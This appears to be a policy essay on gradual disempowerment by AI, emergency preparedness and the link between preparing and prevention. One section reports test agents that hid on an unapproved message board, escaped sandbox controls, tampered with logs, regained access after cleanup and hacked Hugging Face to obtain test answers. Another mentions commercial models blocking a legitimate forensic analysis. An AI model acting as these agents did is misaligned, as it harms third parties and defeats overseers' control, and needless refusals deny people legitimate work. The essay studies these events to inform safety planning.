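Entrenching a rule also makes mistakes harder to fix. Legislators in 2026 know little about what AI systems will be like in 2040. A permanent ban on something harmless, or a permanent right for companies to use AI as they like, could do damage for generations. It makes more sense to entrench people's ability to change the rules than to entrench detailed rules about AI.

### Would people notice and fight back?

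Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and describe feedback that makes the loss of power worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to absorb job losses, so the loss of power could take different courses or reverse instead of reaching everyone.

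These are good reasons to expect a struggle, but weaker reasons to expect people to win it. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government used thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later workers did win the vote and the right to form unions, but employers and armies still needed them. The argument that people could reverse a loss of power later has the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the change from dictatorship to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan partly to investment in education. Those dictatorships needed educated workers, and a government running on AI might not.

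*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for patience on different grounds: a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem, and by then they could use powerful AI to help solve it. The essay also questions whether humanity as a whole would lose power. If people own the AI systems, they receive the income, and the heads of governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to stay in control. Its author expects extreme concentration of power among a few humans, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, to be about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone by AI that does what its owners want.

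That may well be right, but the people outside the small group would still be powerless, and they would need nearly all of the same measures. Owning things also doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to industrialists during it. And some steps can't wait. A parliament could set the rate of an AI tax once it saw what was happening, but it couldn't recruit a human police force after the machines had taken over.

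Perhaps everyone could have a loyal AI representative that protected their interests by reading every bill, warning them about harmful ones and negotiating with other people's representatives. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and governments would have representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone suing a large company today can hope to outsmart its lawyers because both sides rely on human brains, but a cheap AI would probably lose to an expensive one. A company's AI systems could also share a single plan, while millions of personal representatives would pursue different aims.

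David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly told Wiblin that competition could create a race to the bottom even if each person's AI were perfectly loyal. Much depends on whether smarter advisers would help rivals agree to stop racing, and nobody has good evidence on that yet. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* still favours giving people AI representatives, but alongside a state committed to empowering its citizens. A reader commenting on the essay proposed a government-run assembly in which every citizen had an equally powerful AI to debate on their behalf. This would remove the advantage of wealth inside the assembly, but the government would run the computers, so citizens would still need a way to stop it from tampering with them or switching them off.

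## What should governments and communities have ready for an AI emergency?

An AI emergency might leave officials only hours to act, while laws that keep power in many hands can take years to pass. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes two main ways such an emergency could begin. AI could give someone the knowledge to build a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape its developers' control, gather resources and copy itself, which researchers call *loss of control*.

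*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Emergency plans are mostly useful while people can still regain control. After that, people depend on the limits they had already placed on what the AI could reach. A much smaller incident in July 2026 gave companies and governments some unplanned practice.

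### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Some safeguards were switched off, but controls were meant to keep the models off the internet. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out tasks with little human direction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

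The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but those on call advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over a shared server, and take it offline |
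| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

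Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, KQED reported. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI software that sorts its security alerts had flagged the attack, and the company reported it to law enforcement. Staff then wanted an AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff used a downloadable model instead and finished the analysis in hours rather than days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready, which would be a cheap precaution for government security agencies too.

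A rule for when to stop a test could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Staff already knew on 27 June that agents were using the message board and moving around the network, so this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

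OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But this is the company's own assessment, made after the event. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked. A company can also stop a test with little loss, but it might hesitate much longer before stopping a product with millions of paying users.

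Any plan would also have to work at weekends. Starting on a Saturday, the agents went from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

California sued OpenAI in November, and its complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, anyone planning from the public record knows of only about a third of these incidents.

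### Who has to be told?

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Officials often need the information in a report to tell whether an incident meets these conditions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a short report of anything unexpected, anything that reveals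 advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, and any security failure. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The European Union imposes a broader duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay". Reporting doesn't count as admitting fault, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, so companies have one less reason to wait. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

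A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission wouldn't say when it received that filing, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

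British regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, to report a significant incident within 72 hours. The government would learn from such a report that a waterworks had failed, but not that a developer on another continent had lost control of the AI responsible. There was a similar gap after the July break-in. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, and OpenAI had the agents' records, but the two companies didn't compare their evidence until 20 July. An office that received reports from victims and could ask every major developer to check its own tests might have made the connection sooner.

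### Who decides, and with what powers?

RAND has rehearsed this step with officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, run with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, to launch cyberattacks. Later, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download.

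Nobody had agreed beforehand on when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against a company the government had backed meant admitting a failure.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which American players simulated a National Security Council responding to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The players disagreed about whom to blame, and wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused the attack. A good plan would therefore start with steps that help in every case, such as isolating infected systems and switching to backups, and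 leave retaliation until the evidence is clearer.

Many players thought that by the time they knew an AI was responsible, it might be nearly impossible to stop. They wanted secure communications, backup systems and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. But the scenario's designers had decided how far the AI had spread, so the exercises are better evidence about what officials feel they lack than about what would work. The exercises' findings are consistent with an earlier RAND review, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

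British ministers have ample powers once they agree there is an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers serious disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, whatever the cause. Ministers can make regulations at once to seize property or ban activities. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could probably use these regulations to shut down a data centre in Britain, but not one abroad. The government didn't use these powers even during the Covid pandemic, so nobody knows how well they would work.

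A US president can declare an emergency, and a 1934 law allows the president to close or take over communications networks during a war or the threat of one. A 2016 presidential directive made the FBI responsible for pursuing the attackers in a major cyber incident and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping the victims. The directive is better suited to a foreign hacker than to a product that an American company has lost control of. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the federal government to prepare for loss of control as an emergency in its own right. Exercises still tend to focus on foreign states. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one on 21 July in which members of two House committees defended the country against an AI that played China.

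The EU can order a company to recall a model, but its member states control the police, armies and civil protection. Responding to a serious incident would therefore require many governments to agree quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding when to involve other countries. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that existing organisations agree on procedures now, without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. This would be cheap and fairly quick, though the board can't compel a government to do anything.

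### Running essential services by hand

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* suggests switching critical infrastructure to manual control. That works only where manual controls still exist and someone knows how to use them. Ukrainian engineers could restore power by hand after a cyberattack in 2015 because their substations had both. A company that removes the switches and dismisses the engineers can't quickly replace either.

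When criminals locked 22,000 computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual production, and long-retired workers came back to help. Other production lines had to stop. The attack cost the company about £45 million.

Even a rehearsed fallback is usually much worse than the normal service. American rules already require hospitals to plan for working without their computers. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) found that hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week after criminals locked their systems. Among older and disabled patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. Without paper procedures, the harm would presumably have been greater.

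A service can also fail because of a supplier. In June 2024, a cyberattack on a blood-testing company left several large London hospitals unable to match patients' blood as quickly as usual. The health service had to appeal for donors of type O blood, which doctors can give to most people. A hospital's own generator and paper forms would not have replaced the lost testing capacity.

British, American and EU laws require planning more than practice. British councils, hospitals and emergency services must keep plans for continuing their work. American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and write an emergency plan. EU rules require essential companies to have backups and plan for continuity. None of these general duties guarantees that a service could run for a week without its software. A yearly drill could test this and needn't cost much. If 20 control-room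 staff each cost £300 a day, a day's practice would cost £6,000 in staff time. Keeping spare engineers and old-fashioned switches would cost far more, so it makes sense to begin with the services that people die without, such as water, emergency calls and hospital power.

### Telling the public when messages can be faked

Britain, the United States and most EU countries can send a warning to every modern phone in an area without knowing anyone's number. The phones and masts need power, though, and people have to believe the message.

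Mistakes and pranks have already damaged that trust. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii wrongly warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The year before, someone set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas in the middle of the night. *This is Your President Speaking* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) estimated that four small transmitters could deliver a fake presidential alert to most of a 50,000-seat stadium. Faking a nationwide alert this way would take too many transmitters to be practical, so an attacker would probably try to break into the official system instead.

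AI also makes it easy to imitate officials' voices and faces. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* discusses who should speak to the public when false messages flood people's feeds. Choosing a spokesperson isn't enough, because the fakes will look like that person. People need a second source for checking messages that doesn't depend on the same computers, and they need to know about it in advance.

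*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* recommends authenticated messages over analogue channels such as radio. Listeners can't authenticate a voice by ear, but an attacker would need a powerful transmitter to drown out a national station, and engineers can locate such a transmitter. Many Swiss cantons have also named local meeting points where residents can get information and call for help if the phones fail. An AI can't easily impersonate a council worker whom residents already know and can meet in person. Britain has no national network of such meeting points.

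Players in RAND's European exercises found it more useful for officials to give specific, practical advice to the people most exposed than to issue a broad warning or say nothing. People can act on "boil your water until Thursday" more easily than on "be alert to AI threats."

### How recovery begins

By the end of 2026, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all of it within five days. The government's household campaign asks people to prepare for three days, so a family that followed the advice could run out of water before its power returned, even if the operator met its target.

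Repairing computers can take much longer. Criminals locked the Irish health service's systems in May 2021 and handed over the key within a week, but the service didn't finish unlocking its servers until late September. Repairs are harder when an intruder is still active. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI staff closed the gaps they had found, but agents got out by another route two days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the server. Responders then rebuilt the affected systems from scratch, which is slower but safer than removing intruders one at a time. Governments can prepare by keeping clean copies of essential software offline and practising a full rebuild.

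Recovery also includes finding out what went wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. In the OpenAI case, investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The Commission can now demand information from developers, and California can issue subpoenas. The American government had a board for reviewing major cyberattacks but dismissed its members in January 2025.

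### Tegan Maharaj's proposals

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025), an AI researcher with a background in ecology, assumes that AI disasters will happen. She looks for measures that work for a person, a town or a country and carry little risk themselves. She thinks much safety research is too risky because it can make AI more capable or help bad actors improve their systems.

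| Proposal | Main cost | How a capable AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free zones, in buildings or online | Slower work and more staff | Trick someone into bringing in harmful software |
| Human communication channels | A few radios and regular practice | Jam the radios or imitate voices |
| Off switches | Everything that depends on the AI stops | Run copies elsewhere |
| Decentralised resources | Higher running costs | Attack software that every site shares |
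| Warning and quarantine | Monitoring staff and false alarms | Alter the records or find another way out |

Most of these have precedents. Around 2010 the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. So besides being offline, an AI-free zone needs rules about the people and equipment that enter it. Greenblatt reports that the agents in OpenAI's tests tried to tamper with logs, so a warning system should keep its records where the AI can't change them.

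Maharaj doubts that off switches work in practice without AI-free zones, a wider range of people making decisions, and human backups. If hospitals and payments depended on an AI system, switching it off could do more immediate damage than leaving it on, and ministers would be tempted to wait. Her argument is persuasive, but the damage from switching off isn't the only obstacle. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents by giving up one test, but they let the test run. An off switch also needs a rule for when to use it and someone with the authority to use it at any hour.

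A shutdown also has to reach every copy. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. It had been missed even though it was on the company's own computers and the company wanted it shut down. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the weaker law he signed a year later left out that requirement.

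Human channels are the best value on the list. A council could buy handheld radios for a few thousand pounds, and they would be just as useful in a flood. Decentralised power and water cost much more and add little safety if every site runs the same software. All five proposals would probably only delay an AI much more capable than its opponents. They are much more useful in an accident, a criminal attack or a clumsy escape like the one in July, where people could use the delay to regain control.

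### Do neighbourhood ties save lives?

In the first hours of a disaster, most help comes from people nearby. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, relatives and neighbours rescued about 27,000 of the roughly 35,000 people trapped in collapsed buildings. But neighbours were closest whether or not they knew one another, so this is better evidence for teaching ordinary people to do rescues than for encouraging neighbours to get to know each other.

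Aldrich and Sawada provide more direct evidence, finding that fewer people died in the Japanese tsunami where ties were stronger. Their study covered 133 municipalities, where the share of residents who died ranged from zero to 10 percent. But they measured ties indirectly, using low crime rates as a proxy for trust. Well-run towns might have had both less crime and better evacuation plans.

A heatwave is closer to a failure of services, because people die unnoticed at home. *Heat-Related Deaths during the July 1995 Heat Wave in Chicago* (Semenza and colleagues, 1996) compared 339 people who died with others of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. Those who lived alone had 2.3 times the odds of dying. A working air conditioner cut the odds by about 70 percent, so having one mattered at least as much as having company. As in the research on relationships and survival, illness may explain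 part of the link between living alone and dying.

In *Heat Wave* (2002), the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two neighbouring districts of Chicago and found a death rate about ten times higher in the one with emptier streets and weaker community life. The comparison rests on only 19 deaths in one district and 3 in the other.

The evidence on how people cope after a disaster comes from stronger study designs. Researchers had surveyed older residents of Iwanuma, a Japanese city, seven months before the 2011 tsunami, so memories of the disaster couldn't affect their answers about their neighbours. *Can Community Social Cohesion Prevent Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the Aftermath of a Disaster?* (Hikichi and colleagues, 2016) followed about 3,600 of them and found that the odds of post-traumatic stress were about 25 percent lower in more cohesive communities. The city later moved some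 survivors into temporary housing in groups and others individually, by lottery. *Residential relocation and change in social capital* (Hikichi and colleagues, 2017) found that those who moved together socialised more afterwards, while those who moved individually socialised less. A council can use this finding by keeping neighbours together when it evacuates a street.

Strong community ties can also exclude people. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, well-organised village councils in Tamil Nadu got aid to their members quickly but often left out widows and people from lower castes. A local plan therefore needs a list of residents who belong to no club, church or group chat, especially those who depend on medical equipment.

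The Wellington region of New Zealand has more than 100 community emergency hubs, mostly in schools and halls, where residents can organise their own help until officials arrive. Each has a radio link to the local authorities and a written guide that lets people open the hub without special training. Planners designed the hubs for earthquakes, but they would work just as well if an AI had taken down the phones. No trial has tested whether opening hubs like these saves lives, and one would be hard to run because researchers can't control when a disaster happens.

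## Does preparing help or hinder prevention?

Preparing for an AI disaster uses money, time and attention that could go towards stopping one, and it might also change how much risk people accept. The evidence suggests that modest preparations by ordinary households do little to hinder prevention. Preparation is more worrying when the people who decide how fast AI develops expect to escape the consequences.

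### Is resilience pointless if everyone dies?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, makes the bluntest case against preparing. Asked how individuals and societies could become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026) replied that the question seemed to assume humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and thinks that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. He wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and thinks other measures can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

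Stored food can still be worth having if extinction is likely but not certain. In the earlier worked example, £300 of supplies gave one person an expected benefit of £1,300. If the chance of extinction rose from 4 to 60 percent, and every other outcome became proportionally less likely, the expected benefit would fall to about £540, which is still more than the supplies cost. Krueger also warns about gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which many of the same laws serve as both preparation and prevention.

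His argument is stronger as a claim about priorities. Few people know how to make advanced AI safer, so prevention loses scarce expertise if one of them spends a year building a shelter, but almost nothing if a retired plumber does. Two weeks of supplies for everyone in Britain would cost about £4 billion to £6.5 billion at the prices given earlier, but families would mostly take that money from ordinary shopping, not from AI safety. Preparation and prevention compete most inside governments, where the same officials may plan for emergencies and write rules for developers.

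Some preparations could make the danger worse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* pointed out that the best way to prepare would in principle be to invest in AI, get rich as it improved, and buy supplies later, but refused to do this because it would raise the risk of extinction for everyone else. One saver's shares barely affect how much money AI companies can raise, but the objection is serious for a large investor.

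### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Taking more risks because one feels protected is called *risk compensation*. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies have mostly found much smaller effects. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belt laws saved lives and found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

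Flood defences are a worse precedent. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) describes how levees added in New Orleans after a 1965 hurricane encouraged people to build on low ground, much of which Katrina flooded in 2005.

In *Risky business*, Hedlund (2000) offers an explanation for such differences. People are more likely to respond to protection by taking more risk if they notice the protection, feel its effects, have something to gain from the risk, and are free to take it. A family that stores water knows it has that protection but can't release an AI model, while the head of an AI company can release one and could make a fortune by doing so.

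The closest experiments to the question about AI are on climate policy, and they test whether learning how to cope with a disaster weakens support for preventing it. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico and colleagues, 2015) found no sign that it did. In a German experiment reported in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016), people who had read about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere spent more on offsetting their emissions than people who hadn't.

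But *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2017) found that reading about removing carbon dioxide from the air could make climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. So a government might weaken support for AI regulation if it presented its AI emergency plan as a solution, but probably wouldn't if it presented the plan as a poor second best. These experiments measured what people thought or did shortly after reading something, so they can't show how a country would behave after ten years of feeling safe.

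### What is known about technology leaders' shelters

Suppose an executive will release a risky AI system only if their own chance of dying from it is at most 2 percent. If they believe a shelter would save them in half of all disasters, they will accept a 4 percent chance of a disaster, which doubles the risk for everyone without a shelter. This happens even if the shelter wouldn't work, as long as the executive believes it would.

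There is some evidence that leaders take more financial risk when they are protected from losses. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England bankers after nineteenth-century state laws shielded a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Banks whose managers married after these laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more and suffered larger losses in the depression of the 1870s. But the law guaranteed the bankers' protection, and nobody can guarantee protection against an AI disaster.

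The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a meeting in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (passage reproduced on Slashdot). According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, he thought the scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology. He added that going in would be optional.

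The evidence for the remark is the memories of people who were in the room, and the threat he described came from governments rather than from the AI. Neither he nor OpenAI responded when Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment. There is no public evidence that anyone built the bunker, and the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* notes that it is unclear whom he meant by "we". By then he was also spending half his time on AI safety, so he is a poor example of a leader who stopped worrying because he had a way out.

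In 2016 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California he could fly to (quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*). More recently he described heavily reinforced basements, but nothing he would call a bunker (Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*). Business Insider reported that he said in 2023 that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". If he meant it, his supplies give him no reason to take more risks with AGI, though they could still affect how he thinks about smaller disasters.

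Reports about other people often mix facts with guesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has planned an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii. Wired found that it would have its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door, according to Fortune (2024). Zuckerberg compares it to a basement and denies that it is a doomsday bunker. The claim that he is building it because of AI is speculation. The widely repeated claim that about half of the very rich have some "apocalypse insurance" is also speculation, based on an estimate by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

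The headline of The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) is about technology workers buying bunkers, but the article reports only that some Anthropic employees were looking at remote properties. It also describes court filings about the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Foundations linked to FTX had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru for shelters in case a disaster killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity, but they never bought it.

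In October 2026 Altman told Reuters that society would have to tolerate some bad things, such as hacking and scams, to get AI's benefits and keep people free to use it. A Chinese opinion piece, Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), accuses him of asking the public to accept risks while arranging his own escape. The complaint about unequal protection is fair, but no public evidence shows that owning a shelter changed any leader's decision about AI, and competition and money would push leaders to move fast even without one. An escape plan might also fail. A former bodyguard told a BBC reporter that if disaster struck, his team's first priority would be to eliminate their billionaire employer and take the bunker themselves.

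### How preparing could help prevention

*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* reports that people didn't take warnings about AI seriously from someone who lived as though nothing were wrong. It argues that learning to survive without electricity or supply chains would be an "honest signal" because it takes real effort. But it also raises the concern that people would associate preparing with conspiracy theories and take the warnings even less seriously.

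A study of solar power supports the idea that actions persuade. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2018) compared volunteers who promoted solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Those who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited about 63 percent more households than those who hadn't. However, these volunteers were asking neighbours to do the same thing they had done. Someone who stores food might persuade neighbours to store food too, without persuading any of them to support rules for AI companies.

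Preparations can also make it easier to stop using a dangerous technology. Before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. By May 2012 it had switched off every reactor. Electricity became more expensive, but the country kept working because power companies had oil and gas plants to run instead. Germany, by contrast, refused to stop buying Russian gas immediately after Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, because Russia had supplied more than half of its gas imports and it had no quick replacement. A country whose hospitals and banks can run without AI would likewise find it easier to stop using AI, which is probably the best argument that preparing helps prevention.

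Protecting people in early disasters could also preserve the institutions needed to prevent later ones. *Health-care worker mortality and the legacy of the Ebola epidemic* (Evans, Goldstein and Popova, 2015) estimated that Liberia lost about 8 percent of its doctors, nurses and midwives to Ebola. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a similar share of regulators, engineers and legislators would leave a country less able to control AI.

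People can prepare so well that others stop believing in the danger. Programmers spent years fixing computers that might have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the problem had been a hoax. But people can also heed a warning when no disaster follows. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

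### What Cold War civil defence did to public attitudes

Governments spent decades preparing citizens for a nuclear war they were also trying to prevent. Critics suspected a political purpose. E-International Relations' *Civil defence planning in the 1960s & 1970s* argues that civil defence was only ever a way to manage people's emotions and win their consent to Cold War policy.

Official advice meant to calm people could backfire. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to build a shelter at home from doors and bags of earth. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and campaigners used the booklet's advice as evidence that nobody could survive a nuclear war at home. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from about 4,000 in 1979 to around 100,000 in 1984. The planned arrival of American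 cruise missiles was probably a bigger cause, but the booklet clearly didn't calm everyone.

Surveys suggest that most Americans saw no conflict between civil defence and peace. *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context* (Nehnevajsa, 1966) reported on interviews with 1,497 people. Eight in ten thought fallout shelters wouldn't harm the chances of disarmament, and 7 percent thought shelters would improve them. Only 8 percent thought shelters made war more likely. Support for civil defence was as strong among people who fervently wanted disarmament as among everyone else. But the federal Office of Civil Defense paid for the study, which measured opinions about shelters rather than their actual effect on the risk of war.

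Approval also took little effort. Only 1.4 percent of Americans had a fallout shelter in 1962, according to Gizmodo. Nehnevajsa blamed the family shelter programme's poor results on its complexity, since each household had to research, plan, pay for and build its own shelter. A campaign for household AI preparedness would probably do better if it asked households to take a few simple steps.

The few people who took action tended either to protest or to prepare to survive. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. Anti-nuclear activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed the opposite. They rated war as fairly likely but said they weren't worried about it, and had little faith that they could influence politics. Preparing may have led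 them to accept war, as some fear, or fatalistic people may have been more likely to prepare. The studies fit both explanations equally well.

Fiske's review also examines whether making a danger vivid wins support for prevention. In 1983 a huge audience watched *The Day After*, an American television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Viewers thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks and became more pessimistic about surviving it, but repeated studies found no change in their views on policy. One reason may be that 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides. Similarly, 86 percent of Americans already support independent safety standards for AI, but very few treat AI as a top issue. Antinuclear activists differed from other people in that they thought about the danger often and believed they could do something about it.

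There is one hint that people are more willing to risk a disaster if they expect to escape it. *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023) describes a poll about a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Among people who voted for the parties then governing Britain and the United States, support for nuclear retaliation was a third lower if they had been told how the war could affect the whole world's climate. The poll didn't test whether promising people a shelter would raise support again.

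Nuclear weapons differ from AI in ways that affect both sides of the argument. A rival might have seen mass shelters as a sign that a country planned to strike first, but no government would feel threatened by another country's stored water or paper hospital forms. In the Cold War, the governments that promoted civil defence also controlled the weapons. Private companies control much of the dangerous technology in AI, so a government could help the public prepare while restricting those companies.

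### Does preparing make people more anxious?

Almost a third of the Americans in Nehnevajsa's survey thought shelters might make people worry more about war, though they expected this of others more than of themselves. Research on school drills suggests that a drill's effect on anxiety depends on how it is run. *Impacts of school shooter drills on the psychological well-being of American K-12 school communities* (ElSherief and colleagues, 2021) compared social media posts from 114 school communities in the 90 days before and after a drill, and found that signs of stress and anxiety rose by 42 percent. But in *Effects of an Intruder Crisis Drill on Children's Knowledge, Anxiety, and Perceptions of School Safety*, Zhe and Nickerson (2007) gave children calm instruction followed by practice. The children learned what to do and were no more anxious than a comparison group.

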